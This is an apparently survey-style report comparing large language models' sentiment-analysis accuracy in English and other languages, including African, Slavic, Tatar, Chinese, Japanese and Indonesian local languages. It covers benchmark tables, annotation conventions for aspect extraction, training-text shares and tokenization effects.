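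Three examples raised Qwen3's Hausa score by 26 points but its Amharic score by less than one. A model that couldn't read Hausa wouldn't gain so much from three examples, so Qwen3 probably understands more Hausa than its zero-shot score suggests, and the examples probably helped by showing how the annotator used the labels. Its problem in Amharic seems to be with the language itself. The effect isn't limited to small languages, since three examples in English raised Llama 3.3's score by 17 points.

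### More African languages

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), later extended with newer models, covers many more African languages. Its sentiment part combines the AfriSenti tweets with the Nollywood film reviews of NollySenti. The prompts are in English and the texts are in the African languages. The researchers tried five prompts per model and reported the result from the best one.

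GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored an F1 of about 68 on average. Gemma 2 27B scored 63, Llama 3.1 70B scored 52, and Llama 2 7B scored 42. A fine-tuned AfroXLMR, an encoder model adapted from XLM-R for African languages, scored 72. Fine-tuned models therefore lead prompted ones by much less here than in SAINT's Hausa data.

Reporting only the best prompt's score favours the weaker models. Averaging over all five prompts instead lowers GPT-4o's score by 3 points, Llama 3.1 70B's by 9 and Gemma 2 9B's by 12. These drops are as large as many of the gaps between languages, so a study that tries one prompt can easily exaggerate or hide a gap. The choice of prompt also matters in practice, because users who have no labelled texts in their language can't tell which prompt is best.

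AfroBench's summary table compares English with the average of 14 African languages, but it leaves out sentiment. Its closest task is topic labelling, where the model chooses one topic for each text. The texts are translations of the same sentences, so each topic makes up the same share of the texts in every language.

| Model | Release | English | African average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 2024 | 86.3 | 42.0 | 44.3 |
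| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 89.3 | 66.6 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 87.3 | 74.2 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 88.7 | 81.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 89.2 | 83.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 86.8 | 84.9 | 1.9 |

The models' English scores range only from 86 to 90, but their averages for African languages differ by a factor of two, so the English scores are almost no help in choosing a model for Yoruba or Zulu.

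Sentiment gaps may be larger than topic gaps. A sentence about a football match usually contains a word or name that reveals the topic, even to a model with a poor grasp of the language, but whether the writer was pleased with the match can depend on a single negation or idiom. However, the ParlaSent gaps are smaller for sentiment than for topic, though the models there had to choose among 22 topics.

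### Does the gap shrink with newer models?

On the same test, the gap usually shrinks from one generation of large models to the next. For OpenAI's models on ParlaSent, it fell from 7 points with GPT-3.5 to 4 with GPT-4o and 2 with GPT-5. On the MultiEmo reviews, the average gap over ten languages fell from 11.8 points with GPT-3.5 to 6.9 with GPT-4, although it grew in Chinese. On AfroBench's topic task, Gemma's gap fell from 44 to 13 points in about a year, though part of the early decline came from using a larger model.

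Earlier results are consistent with this. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (PNAS, 2024), Rathje and colleagues had successive GPT models rate sentiment, emotions and offensiveness in tweets and news headlines in 12 languages. Newer versions did better, and the improvement was largest in the less widely spoken languages.

One would expect this pattern if models are already close to the limit set by annotator disagreement in English, but not in languages such as Hausa.

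SAINT has a counterexample in GPT-4.1-mini, which came out in April 2025, nine months after GPT-4o-mini. Its zero-shot score is the same as the older model's in English but 5 points lower in Amharic and 15 points lower in Hausa, so the gap between English and Hausa grew from 5 to 20 points. With three examples, it trails the older model by only 3 points in Hausa, so the zero-shot drop may mostly come from guessing the annotator's conventions less well. Still, a company that switched to the newer model after testing it only in English wouldn't have noticed the drop, and small, cheap models are the ones companies are most likely to run on millions of reviews.

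All the models in this section date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer models have superseded them, including GPT-5. The scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are mainly of historical interest. For well-covered European languages, GPT-5's gap was already about as small as ParlaSent can measure, so current models probably have no gap there that would matter to most users. For African languages, the 2025 models still differed so much from one another that it would be unwise to assume the gap is now negligible.

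The final table lists the main zero-shot gaps from smallest to largest. A negative gap means the model scored higher in that language than in English. The years are when the models were released. Each gap is in points of its study's own measure, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Languages | Texts | Model | Year | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | social media | GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −8.8 |
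| Amharic | social media, news comments | GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −4.9 |
| Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian | parliamentary debates | GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 |
| 14 African languages (topic, not sentiment) | translated sentences | GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 4.9 |
| Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian | parliamentary debates | Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 5 |
| Hausa | social media, news comments | GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 5.4 |
| Nine European and Asian languages | machine-translated reviews | GPT-4 | 2023 | 5.8 |
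| 14 African languages (topic, not sentiment) | translated sentences | Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 13.1 |
| Polish | original reviews | GPT-4 | 2023 | 17.2 |
| Hausa | social media, news comments | GPT-4.1-mini | 2025 | 20.3 |
| Amharic | social media, news comments | Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 21.9 |
| Hausa | social media, news comments | gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 26.5 |

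## The gap when opinions are extracted from text

The gap between a model's scores in English and in other languages is wider when it has to extract each opinion in a text than when it gives the whole text one label. For extraction, the gap is usually about 5 to 15 points in well-covered European languages. It tends to grow as the answer gets longer, mainly once the model has to copy the exact words that name the thing being judged.

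### Restaurant reviews in seven European languages

Fehle and colleagues ran their four ABSA tasks on restaurant reviews in seven languages. They gave the training sets nearly the same mix of categories in every language, but the test sets kept their original mixes and contain different reviews, so some could still be harder than others.

The table gives micro-F1 for Gemma 3 27B with 50 labelled examples in the prompt. The instructions were in the language of the reviews.

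| Language | Category | Category, polarity | Target, category, polarity | All four elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.4 | 75.7 | 68.5 | 51.1 |
| German | 77.4 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 41.5 |
| Czech | 74.5 | 70.1 | 60.6 | no data |
| Spanish | 75.2 | 72.5 | 59.3 | no data |
| Russian | 75.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | no data |
| Dutch | 78.6 | 75.1 | 58.4 | no data |
| French | 70.1 | 66.8 | 55.1 | no data |
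| *Average English lead* | *2.2* | *3.2* | *9.3* | *9.6 (German only)* |

On the simplest task, English ties with German and trails Dutch by 1.3 points. When the model must also give the polarity, German scores slightly higher than English. When it must name the target as well, English leads every other language by at least 5.6 points and leads Dutch by 10.1.

Fehle and colleagues built the German dataset for quadruples themselves, matching the English one in size and annotation rules. A student labelled 2,124 sentences, and a more experienced annotator then proposed changes to 184 of them.

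Fehle and colleagues tested the differences between languages for models they had trained separately in each one, and found only a few isolated differences that were statistically significant. Spanish's 0.4-point lead over Russian is therefore not evidence that models do better in Spanish. English comes first in all six comparisons on the three-element task, but all six use the same English test set, so English could lead each time because those reviews happen to be easier.

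Memorisation may also help the English scores, because the English reviews are public, whereas Fehle and colleagues share the German quadruples only on request, to keep them out of training data. The French result is probably partly due to the French dataset, since Gemma does worst in French on all three tasks even though French has far more digital text than Czech.

### Why exact wording is costly

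Part of the widening arises because errors compound when an answer has several elements. If a model gets each element right 95% of the time in English and 92% of the time in another language, with independent errors, the gap is 3 points for an answer with one element and 10 points for an answer with four (81% against 72%).

When scores are low, the gap shrinks instead of growing as more elements must be correct. Scores of 60% and 50% per element are 10 points apart, but the corresponding scores for getting all four elements right are only 7 points apart (13% and 6%). For weak models, or languages that models handle badly, the ratio between two scores is therefore more informative than the difference.

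Some elements also add much more to the gap than others. In *Evaluating Zero-Shot Multilingual Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o for pairs of target and polarity, and then for triplets that also included a category. GPT-4o scored 10.7 points higher in English than in Russian on pairs and 9.8 points higher on triplets. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, the gap was 17.5 points on pairs and 11.1 on triplets. Finding the target is harder in Russian than in English, but choosing a category from a fixed list seems to be about as easy in both.

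The effect of examples also suggests that the target is a source of the gap. In Fehle and colleagues' six non-English languages, Gemma 3 scored 1 to 6 points lower without examples than with them on the category and polarity task, and 13 to 22 points lower on the task that also requires the target. Both tasks use the same reviews, so comprehension of the reviews can't explain that difference. The examples probably indicated which words the annotators mark.

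The annotation conventions are easy to get wrong. In the Spanish review "La comida estuvo muy sabrosa" (the food was very tasty), the annotators marked "comida" as the target, so a model that returned "La comida", with the article, got no credit. Most public ABSA data is in English, so models have probably been trained on far more examples of the English conventions than of the Spanish or Russian ones.

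However, misplaced boundaries are a minority of the errors. Over 70% of GPT-4o's zero-shot errors were either targets that the annotators hadn't marked at all or marked targets that the model missed. One English review in the 2016 data consists only of "Yum!", and the annotators marked no target because no word names the food. Claude 3.5 returned "Yum" as the target. The larger difficulty is therefore deciding what counts as a target, which also depends on convention. The 70% is an average over five languages, so it doesn't show whether English and Russian errors are of different kinds.

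### Sentiment as two numbers

*DimABSA* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 42,590 sentences in English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar. Most are from reviews of restaurants, laptops and hotels, and the rest are from financial reports. Each opinion has separate scores from 1 to 9 for valence and arousal instead of a polarity. Five people scored every opinion, and the researchers averaged their scores after discarding outliers.

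The dataset was used in a competition at SemEval-2026, the latest in the series that produced the 2016 restaurant reviews. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In the simplest task, the program receives the target and only has to score it. In the triplet task it must find the target and the opinion phrase and then score the opinion, and in the quadruple task it must also choose a category. These triplets contain an opinion phrase where Fehle and colleagues' contain a category, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

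Exact match doesn't work for scores with decimals, so the organisers defined a continuous F1. A prediction gets no credit unless its words (and its category, in the quadruple task) match the annotation exactly. If they match, the credit is

1 − √((Vp − Vg)² + (Ap − Ag)²) / √128

where Vp and Ap are the predicted valence and arousal, and Vg and Ag are the annotators' values. The square root of 128, about 11.31, is the largest possible distance, between (1, 1) and (9, 9).

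For example, if a program finds the right words and predicts a valence of 7.5 and an arousal of 6, while the annotators gave 8 and 7, the distance is √(0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.12 and the credit is 1 − 1.12/11.31 ≈ 0.90. Continuous F1 is the ordinary F1 formula with the total credit in place of the number of correct predictions.

This measure penalizes errors in wording more heavily than errors in sentiment. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a program gives a "spicy" soup 7.5 on both scales, while the annotators gave it 3.5 on both. The program has mistaken a complaint for a compliment but still gets half a point. In the same example, it gets no points for returning "friendly" where the annotators marked "always friendly". Differences between languages on this measure therefore mostly reflect how well models extract the exact words that annotators marked.

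Lee and colleagues also converted the valence scores into positive, neutral and negative labels and ran the same models again. The table gives the F1 of GPT-5 mini, a small version of GPT-5, with no examples in the prompt.

| Restaurant reviews | Polarity, target given | Target, opinion phrase, polarity | The same plus category |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
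| Ukrainian | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Tatar | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When GPT-5 mini is given the target of an opinion, it judges polarity slightly better in Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese than in English, and one point worse in Tatar. When it has to find the opinions itself, it scores 14 to 25 points higher in English than in the other languages. The sentences in the first column differ from those in the other two, but they come from the same kinds of review. For this model, misjudging whether an opinion is positive or negative explains very little of the extraction gap.

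### The same reviews in Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar

The English reviews in DimABSA come from Yelp and the Russian ones from the 2016 competition, so an accuracy gap between the two languages could be due to the texts. The Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar sets are a better test because they contain the same reviews. Lee and colleagues machine-translated the Russian reviews into the other two languages, and native speakers corrected the results. The test set for extraction has 630 sentences and 1,310 opinions in each of the three languages.

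The table shows continuous F1 on triplets. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the four open models on 1,240 labelled sentences per language. The last row shows the score of the best competition entry in each language.

| Model | Russian | Ukrainian | Tatar | Loss from Russian to Tatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no examples | 0.402 | 0.401 | 0.342 | 15% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no examples | 0.403 | 0.408 | 0.350 | 13% |
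| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.202 | 40% |
| Ministral 3 14B, fine-tuned | 0.177 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.459 | 0.452 | 0.410 | 11% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, fine-tuned | 0.426 | 0.425 | 0.358 | 16% |
| Best competition entry | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.512 | 12% |

The larger models do almost as well in Ukrainian as in Russian, a closely related language. Every model does worse in Tatar, a Turkic language with much less digital text. The loss is 35% to 40% for the two models with 14 billion parameters and 11% to 16% for the others. Both small models had as many Tatar training sentences as the large ones, so they were probably worse at Tatar before that training. Llama 3.3 lost the least, although Meta lists neither Russian nor Tatar among its supported languages.

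It is unclear how much of the loss is due to the language itself. A native speaker had to correct 45.5% of the machine-translated Tatar items, compared with 35.6% in Ukrainian. With that many errors, some probably slipped through, and even correct sentences may read like translations. The average sentiment scores and the figures for agreement between annotators are identical in the three languages, so the researchers evidently carried the labels over from the Russian. A sentence that became milder in Tatar would have kept its original score.

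These flaws would make Tatar look harder than it is, but translation could also make it look easier. In Lee and colleagues' sample sentences, the Tatar words for "portion", "music" and "café" are spelled exactly as in Russian. A model that knows Russian can pick out these targets without knowing much Tatar. Reviews that Tatar speakers write themselves may contain fewer words that match Russian.

Lee and colleagues also got an odd result from the fine-tuned Llama 3.3. When they gave it the target and asked only for the polarity, its F1 fell from 0.67 in Russian to 0.37 in Tatar. That is a 45% loss, compared with 11% for extracting triplets, which should be the harder task. None of the other models shows anything like this, so something may have gone wrong in that training run. This is a reason not to rely too much on the exact loss of any one model.

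### The best systems

The best entries for restaurant reviews scored 0.702 on triplets in English, 0.579 in Russian and 0.512 in Tatar. The winning English team, Takoyaki, searched the training data for reviews similar to the one being analyzed and put them in the prompt for Gemini 3.0 Pro. It repeated this with several search methods and kept the opinions on which the answers agreed.

Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) describe the winning Tatar system in *nchellwig at SemEval-2026 Task 3*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, ran it 15 times on each review and kept only the opinions that a majority of the runs returned. Voting raised the Tatar score from 48.9 to 51.0 out of 100, but the English score only from 69.7 to 69.9. In Tatar, precision rose by four points and recall stayed the same, so voting removed wrong answers without finding new opinions. The larger gain in Tatar suggests that the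 model's Tatar answers varied more from run to run than its English ones, although the gain on Tatar triplets wasn't statistically significant.

Disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the lower scores in Russian. Pairs of annotators agreed on target, category and opinion phrase together at an F1 of 0.70 for the English restaurant reviews and 0.73 for the Russian ones. The best quadruple systems scored 0.65 in English and 0.56 in Russian, so the English system is close to the agreement between annotators, while the Russian one is well below it.

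The kind of product reviewed can affect scores more than the language does. The best score on quadruples for English laptop reviews was 0.423, lower than the 0.474 for Tatar restaurant reviews. The laptop data has 148 categories and the restaurant data has 18, five of which cover almost 98% of the restaurant opinions. Comparing average scores for English and Tatar would therefore be misleading if only one of the averages included laptops.

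### Why Chinese and Japanese also score low

Chinese and Japanese have plenty of digital text, but GPT-5 mini does worse on them than on Tatar. Without examples, its continuous F1 on triplets is 0.319 for Chinese restaurants, 0.237 for Chinese laptops and 0.173 for Japanese hotels. The English scores are 0.499 for restaurants and 0.449 for laptops.

Lee and colleagues suggest that models learn the structures needed for extraction better from English and Slavic text than from Chinese or Japanese. That may be true, but the same models have little trouble classifying the sentiment itself. When GPT-5 mini is given the target, its polarity F1 is 0.75 on Chinese text about laptops and 0.66 on English text about them.

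Wu, Rusnachenko and Liang (2026), in *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3*, found much the same with valence and arousal. They fine-tuned XLM-R to score given targets, and its average error was 0.75 in Chinese and 1.47 in English. GPT-5.2, with six examples in the prompt, also made smaller errors in Chinese, though Llama 3 70B did better in English. The comparison slightly favors Chinese because the Chinese scores lie closer to the middle of the scale, so even a program that always guessed near the middle would make smaller errors in Chinese. The Chinese restaurant set also has more than twice as many training sentences as the English one.

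Models probably score low on triplets largely because they mark the wrong phrase boundaries. The annotation rules include modifiers such as "very" in the opinion phrase but exclude unnecessary words. One Chinese reviewer calls the service 根本爛透了, "absolutely terrible". The annotators marked 根本爛透 and left off the final particle 了, which adds no sentiment. A model that copies all five characters identifies the right opinion but gets no credit. Chinese and Japanese also don't put spaces between words, so models have fewer visible cues about where a phrase should end.

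If this is right, the gap should shrink when models learn the annotators' habits, and it does. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 scored 0.479 for Chinese restaurants and 0.469 for Japanese hotels, slightly more than its 0.459 in Russian. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.540 in Japanese and 0.544 for English restaurants. The models didn't become fluent in Japanese from 1,600 hotel reviews, so they must already have known most of what they needed.

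Examples in the prompt are a weaker remedy. With 256 of them, GPT-5 mini's triplet scores changed as follows:

| Reviews | No examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|
| English restaurants | 0.499 | 0.625 |
| Chinese restaurants | 0.319 | 0.400 |
| Chinese laptops | 0.237 | 0.293 |
| Japanese hotels | 0.173 | 0.326 |
| Russian restaurants | 0.402 | 0.422 |
| Tatar restaurants | 0.342 | 0.368 |

Japanese gains the most from adding examples to the prompt, but its score is still far below that of the fine-tuned models. The English lead over Russian grows from 10 to 20 points because the examples help a lot in English and hardly at all in Russian. It isn't clear why. Anyone who tests the examples only in English could easily overestimate how much they help in other languages.

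Some of the gap remains even in the best competition entries, which scored 0.564 on triplets for Chinese restaurants and 0.584 for Japanese hotels. Annotators also agreed less in these languages, with agreement of about 0.65 on target, category and opinion phrase together, compared with 0.70 for English restaurants. Inconsistent annotation may explain part of the remaining gap.

### Earlier studies

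Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison before DimABSA with *M-ABSA*, a dataset of 21 languages. They took about 2,000 English sentences from each of seven domains, including hotels, phones and online courses, and translated them into 20 languages with Google Translate. They put numbered brackets around each target in the English text so that they could find the matching words in the translation.

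They then trained Google's multilingual model mT5 on only the English part and tested it on all 21 languages. The scores therefore measure cross-lingual transfer, which exaggerates the English lead. The model is also small and far behind current ones. The table shows micro-F1 for five of the languages, averaged over the seven domains.

| Language | Target, polarity | Share of the English score | Target, category, polarity | Share of the English score |
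|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.7 | | 47.7 | |
| German | 50.6 | 76% | 34.0 | 71% |
| Chinese | 46.2 | 69% | 26.6 | 56% |
| Russian | 36.3 | 54% | 22.6 | 47% |
| Swahili | 28.9 | 43% | 16.0 | 33% |

The gap between English and Swahili falls from 38 points to 32 when the model also has to give the category, because all the scores are lower. But the Swahili score falls from 43% to 33% of the English score, and the scores in the other languages also fall relative to English.

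The quality of the Swahili data may explain part of this. As a check, the researchers translated a sample of sentences again without the brackets and counted how many of the marked targets appeared in the new version. The share was 82% for German but only 60% for Swahili. A model could therefore find a valid Swahili phrase that doesn't match the one in the dataset. No native speakers took part in the evaluation, so nobody knows how often this happened. Translation can't be the only cause, because Korean reached 76% on the same check and still scored only 18.9 on triplets, not far above Swahili.

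The usual reference for zero-shot results is a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which tested GPT-4o and eight other models on the 2016 restaurant reviews. On pairs of target and polarity, the models averaged 51.5 in English, 42.7 in Spanish, 40.8 in French, 40.4 in Dutch and 33.8 in Russian. All nine scored highest in English. The prompts were in English, which may have raised the English scores a little.

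Larger models scored higher, but they didn't always narrow the gap between languages. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 in several sizes. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 54.6 in English and 37.2 in Russian, and the version with 72 billion scored 67.9 and 46.7, so the English lead over Russian grew from 17 to 21 points. The English lead over Dutch shrank from 12 points to 8.

XLM-R, a much smaller and older model, scored 72.9 in English, 72.7 in Spanish and 66.7 in Russian after the researchers trained it on labelled reviews. The Russian reviews therefore can't be much harder to analyse than the English ones, so most of Qwen's 21-point gap must have other causes.

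## Training text and tokenization

The most common explanation for these gaps is that language models are trained on far less text in some languages than in others. This explains much of the gap for languages with almost no text online, but much less of the variation among languages that have plenty.

### How much text there is

Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their training text, so researchers usually quote the shares in Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers start from. Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, list these shares for a crawl from early 2025:

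| Language | Share of the crawl | English pages for each page in this language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.37% | 1 |
| Spanish | 4.64% | 9 |
| French | 4.52% | 10 |
| Arabic | 0.66% | 66 |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 220 |
| Yoruba | 0.0009% | 48,000 |

A monthly crawl has two to three billion pages, so the Yoruba share is roughly 20,000 to 30,000 pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English.

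These shares, like the resource classes, don't follow the number of speakers. For *MUBENCH*, a benchmark covering 61 languages, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted tokens instead of pages in three crawls from 2022 to 2024. Icelandic, with about 300,000 native speakers, had 0.04% of the tokens, while Javanese, with 69 million, had a share that rounded to 0.00%.

These shares are only a rough guide to a model's training text, because a developer can filter the archive, add books and other sources, or repeat the same Yoruba page many times.

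### Why scarce text is often poor text

The little text that exists is also less reliable. Common Crawl uses a program that recognises 160 languages, and counts each page under the language the program ranks first. Small error rates matter a lot when one language has so much more text than another. Suppose the program labelled one English page in 100,000 as Yoruba. Those pages would make up 0.0004% of the crawl but nearly half of everything counted as Yoruba, so a developer using the "Yoruba" pages would be training partly on English. In February 2026 Common Crawl released *CommonLID*, a benchmark in 109 languages for testing how well such programs work on real web pages.

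Another problem is that native speakers of some languages spell the same word in different ways, so each spelling appears in the training text less often than a single standard form would. For *NusaX* (Winata, Aji and colleagues, 2022), native speakers translated Indonesian comments and reviews into ten local languages, and a second native speaker checked each translation. In a sample of 100 corrected translations per language, 14 of the Balinese and 12 of the Javanese corrections changed the spelling of a word that native speakers write in more than one way.

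The kind of text matters too. Scripture, encyclopedia articles and machine-translated pages often make up a large part of what is online in a small language, and they contain few opinions like those in hotel reviews. The Buginese Wikipedia, for example, is 1.8 MB, about as much text as three novels, and hardly any of it expresses an opinion.

### Instructions mostly in English

Instruction tuning uses a second, much smaller set of training examples. The companies behind the main commercial models don't publish its language mix, but there is indirect evidence that it leans heavily towards English.

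Ojewale and colleagues translated 371 prompts whose instructions a script can check, such as a ban on commas or a minimum number of words. Native speakers corrected the translations. The table compares the small model Qwen3 8B's scores on these prompts with its scores on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with four answers per question.

| Task | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Yoruba |
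|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 87.6 | 61.5 | 56.6 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 17.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 92.6 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 87.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 |

In French the model reads almost as well as in English, but it follows instructions much less reliably. English-heavy instruction data could explain this better than a shortage of French web text, which should have hurt reading as well. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a checking script designed for English could misjudge some French answers. In Yoruba the model fails at both tasks, and its reading score is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

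In most sentiment studies, the instructions are in English and only the review is in the other language, which probably avoids some of this problem. But instruction data also contains examples of solved tasks. If nearly all of them are in English, that would help explain why GPT-5 mini judged polarity well in Russian and Chinese restaurant reviews but scored far lower than in English at extracting the opinions.

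### How a tokenizer cuts up text

A language model doesn't receive letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with a number. Most tokenizers get their list from a procedure called byte-pair encoding:

1. The list starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, most accented letters take two, and a letter in the Hindi, Bengali or Telugu script takes three.
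2. The procedure goes through a large sample of text, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, and adds the joined pair to the list as a new piece.
3. It repeats this, treating the joined pair as a single piece, until the list reaches a planned size, often 100,000 to 250,000 pieces.

Suppose the sample contains "good" a million times and "dára", a Yoruba word for "good", ten times. The procedure soon joins "g", "o", "o" and "d" into one piece, but it never makes "dára" a single piece, because millions of other pairs are more frequent. The tokenizer might instead cut the word into "d", "á" and "ra", which are on the list because they are common in Spanish or English. For a script that is rare in the sample, the procedure may not even join the three bytes of a single letter.

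OpenAI released a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. As an example, its *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives one greeting in 20 languages, with token counts for the old tokenizer and the new one. In the greeting, the model introduces itself by name, calls itself a new type of language model, and ends with "it's nice to meet you!", which in Telugu is "మిమ్మల్ని కలిసినందుకు సంతోషం!"

| Language | Tokens, old tokenizer | Tokens, new tokenizer |
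|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Spanish | 29 | 26 |
| Italian | 34 | 28 |
| Russian | 39 | 23 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |

The Telugu greeting has 14 words and fewer than 100 characters, counting vowel signs, spaces and punctuation. The old tokenizer turned it into 159 tokens, so it must have split many characters into several pieces. The new tokenizer uses about three tokens per Telugu word, compared with 1.4 per English word.

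OpenAI's comparison used only a greeting, in languages that OpenAI chose. Microsoft compared the same two tokenizers on longer texts and found that the new one needs 79% fewer tokens for Malayalam and 38% fewer for Kashmiri, but makes no difference for Manipuri.

The number of tokens a text needs also depends on the model. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that technical teaching material in Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as in English with GPT-4o, but 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5 and Mistral. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) examined ten popular models and found that a sentence in a low-resource language generally takes several times as many tokens as its English counterpart. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025), which covers more than 200 languages, reports that many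 languages with non-Latin scripts or complex word forms need three to five times as many tokens as English.

Other European languages were also at a disadvantage until recently. According to *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), GPT-4's tokenizer used about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian.

Users who pay per token pay more for such languages. It is less clear that they also get worse answers.

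### How splitting could hide a word's sentiment

A model stores a set of learned numbers, called an embedding, for each token. If "excellent" is a single token, its embedding can reflect that the word is praise, because the word appears in a huge number of training reviews. If a Telugu word for "excellent" is split into six tokens, each token also occurs in many unrelated words, so its embedding carries little information about sentiment. The model then has to recognise the combination, with fewer examples to learn from.

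A tokenizer can also obscure negation by splitting a word in the wrong place. In Swahili, "anapenda" means "he or she likes" and "hapendi" means "he or she doesn't like", with the prefix "ha-" marking the negation. If a tokenizer split "hapendi" into "hap" and "endi", the token containing the negative marker would also contain part of the verb, so it would vary from verb to verb.

Informal spelling makes tokenization problems worse. Winata and colleagues mention a reviewer who wrote "kangeeeen" for "kangen", the Indonesian word for missing someone. The longer spelling shows stronger feeling, but a tokenizer will probably split it into different pieces from the ordinary word.

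All of this is plausible, but models also handle many English words that are split into pieces, including typos and rare names. The question is how much the splitting reduces accuracy.

### Does heavier splitting predict more errors?

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in five subjects and 16 African languages. For every model and subject, accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word. This link was statistically significant in 24 of the 50 model-subject pairs, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

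All fifty tests agree, but they reuse the same languages and largely the same questions, so they aren't fifty separate confirmations. Four of the smaller models (Aya 23, Phi-4, Pixtral and Qwen2.5 32B) account for ten of the 12 strongest results, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for none. Lundin and colleagues point out that a language with little training text also gets few pieces in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so heavy splitting may simply be a sign that the model was trained on little text in that language.

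DeepSeek's R1 and V3 use the same tokenizer and were built from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained R1 further to reason step by step. V3 scores 34 points lower in the African languages than in English, while R1 scores only 23 points lower. The tokenizer and the original training text can't explain this difference of 11 points, about a third of V3's gap, unless further training can undo their effects.

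### The same reviews in twelve languages

Multiple-choice questions test knowledge as well as language. NusaX is more useful here because it tests sentiment and uses the same texts in every language. Winata and colleagues translated 1,000 Indonesian comments and reviews, from sites such as Twitter and TripAdvisor, into English and 10 other languages. Each language's test set has 400 of these texts, with the same mix of positive, neutral and negative.

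Researchers trained several systems on 500 labelled reviews in each of 12 languages. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained only on those reviews, had a macro-F1 between 73 and 77 in every language, so the translated reviews seem to be about equally hard in all of them. The large version of XLM-R, which was pretrained on web text in about 100 languages, scored 92.6 in English and 65.5 in Toba Batak. With this pretraining, it beat logistic regression by 17 points in English but trailed it by 11 in Toba Batak. This is probably the clearest evidence that training text causes much of the gap.

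Putri (2025), in *Adapting Language Models to Indonesian Local Languages*, ran a harder test of cross-lingual transfer, training XLM-R only on the Indonesian reviews and then testing it on the ten local languages. The table sets Putri's scores beside two results from Winata and colleagues. The overlap column gives the score that an unchanged copy of the Indonesian sentence gets as a translation, on a common measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100. A high score means that the two languages share many words.

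| Language | In XLM-R's training text? | Overlap with Indonesian | Macro-F1, trained on Indonesian reviews | Macro-F1, large XLM-R trained on this language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | yes | 9.3 | 81 | 84.2 |
| Minangkabau | no | 18.1 | 75 | 83.1 |
| Banjarese | no | 16.0 | 75 | 86.3 |
| Sundanese | yes | 9.2 | 72 | 86.0 |
| Balinese | no | 10.0 | 62 | 77.1 |
| Ngaju | no | 7.5 | 61 | 73.3 |
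| Madurese | no | 5.1 | 57 | 74.9 |
| Acehnese | no | 5.9 | 55 | 75.9 |
| Toba Batak | no | 4.3 | 33 | 65.5 |
| Buginese | no | 3.4 | 28 | 70.0 |

Putri sorts the languages into three groups. XLM-R does well in languages that were in its training text (72 to 81), moderately in languages related to one of those (55 to 75), and badly in languages that were neither in the training text nor closely related to any language there (28 to 33). Giving every review the same label would score 18, so the model extracted little information from the Buginese text.

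The boundary between the lower two groups is a bit arbitrary. XLM-R's training text contained no more Madurese than Buginese, and Putri's text groups Buginese with the related languages while the results table lists it as unseen. Among the eight languages missing from the training text, scores fall almost steadily as the overlap with Indonesian decreases. Javanese and Sundanese share about as many words with Indonesian as Balinese does, but they score 10 to 19 points higher, presumably because the training text included some of both. There can't have been much, given how little Javanese there is on the web, so modest amounts of text seem to help a lot when a model has already learned a related language.

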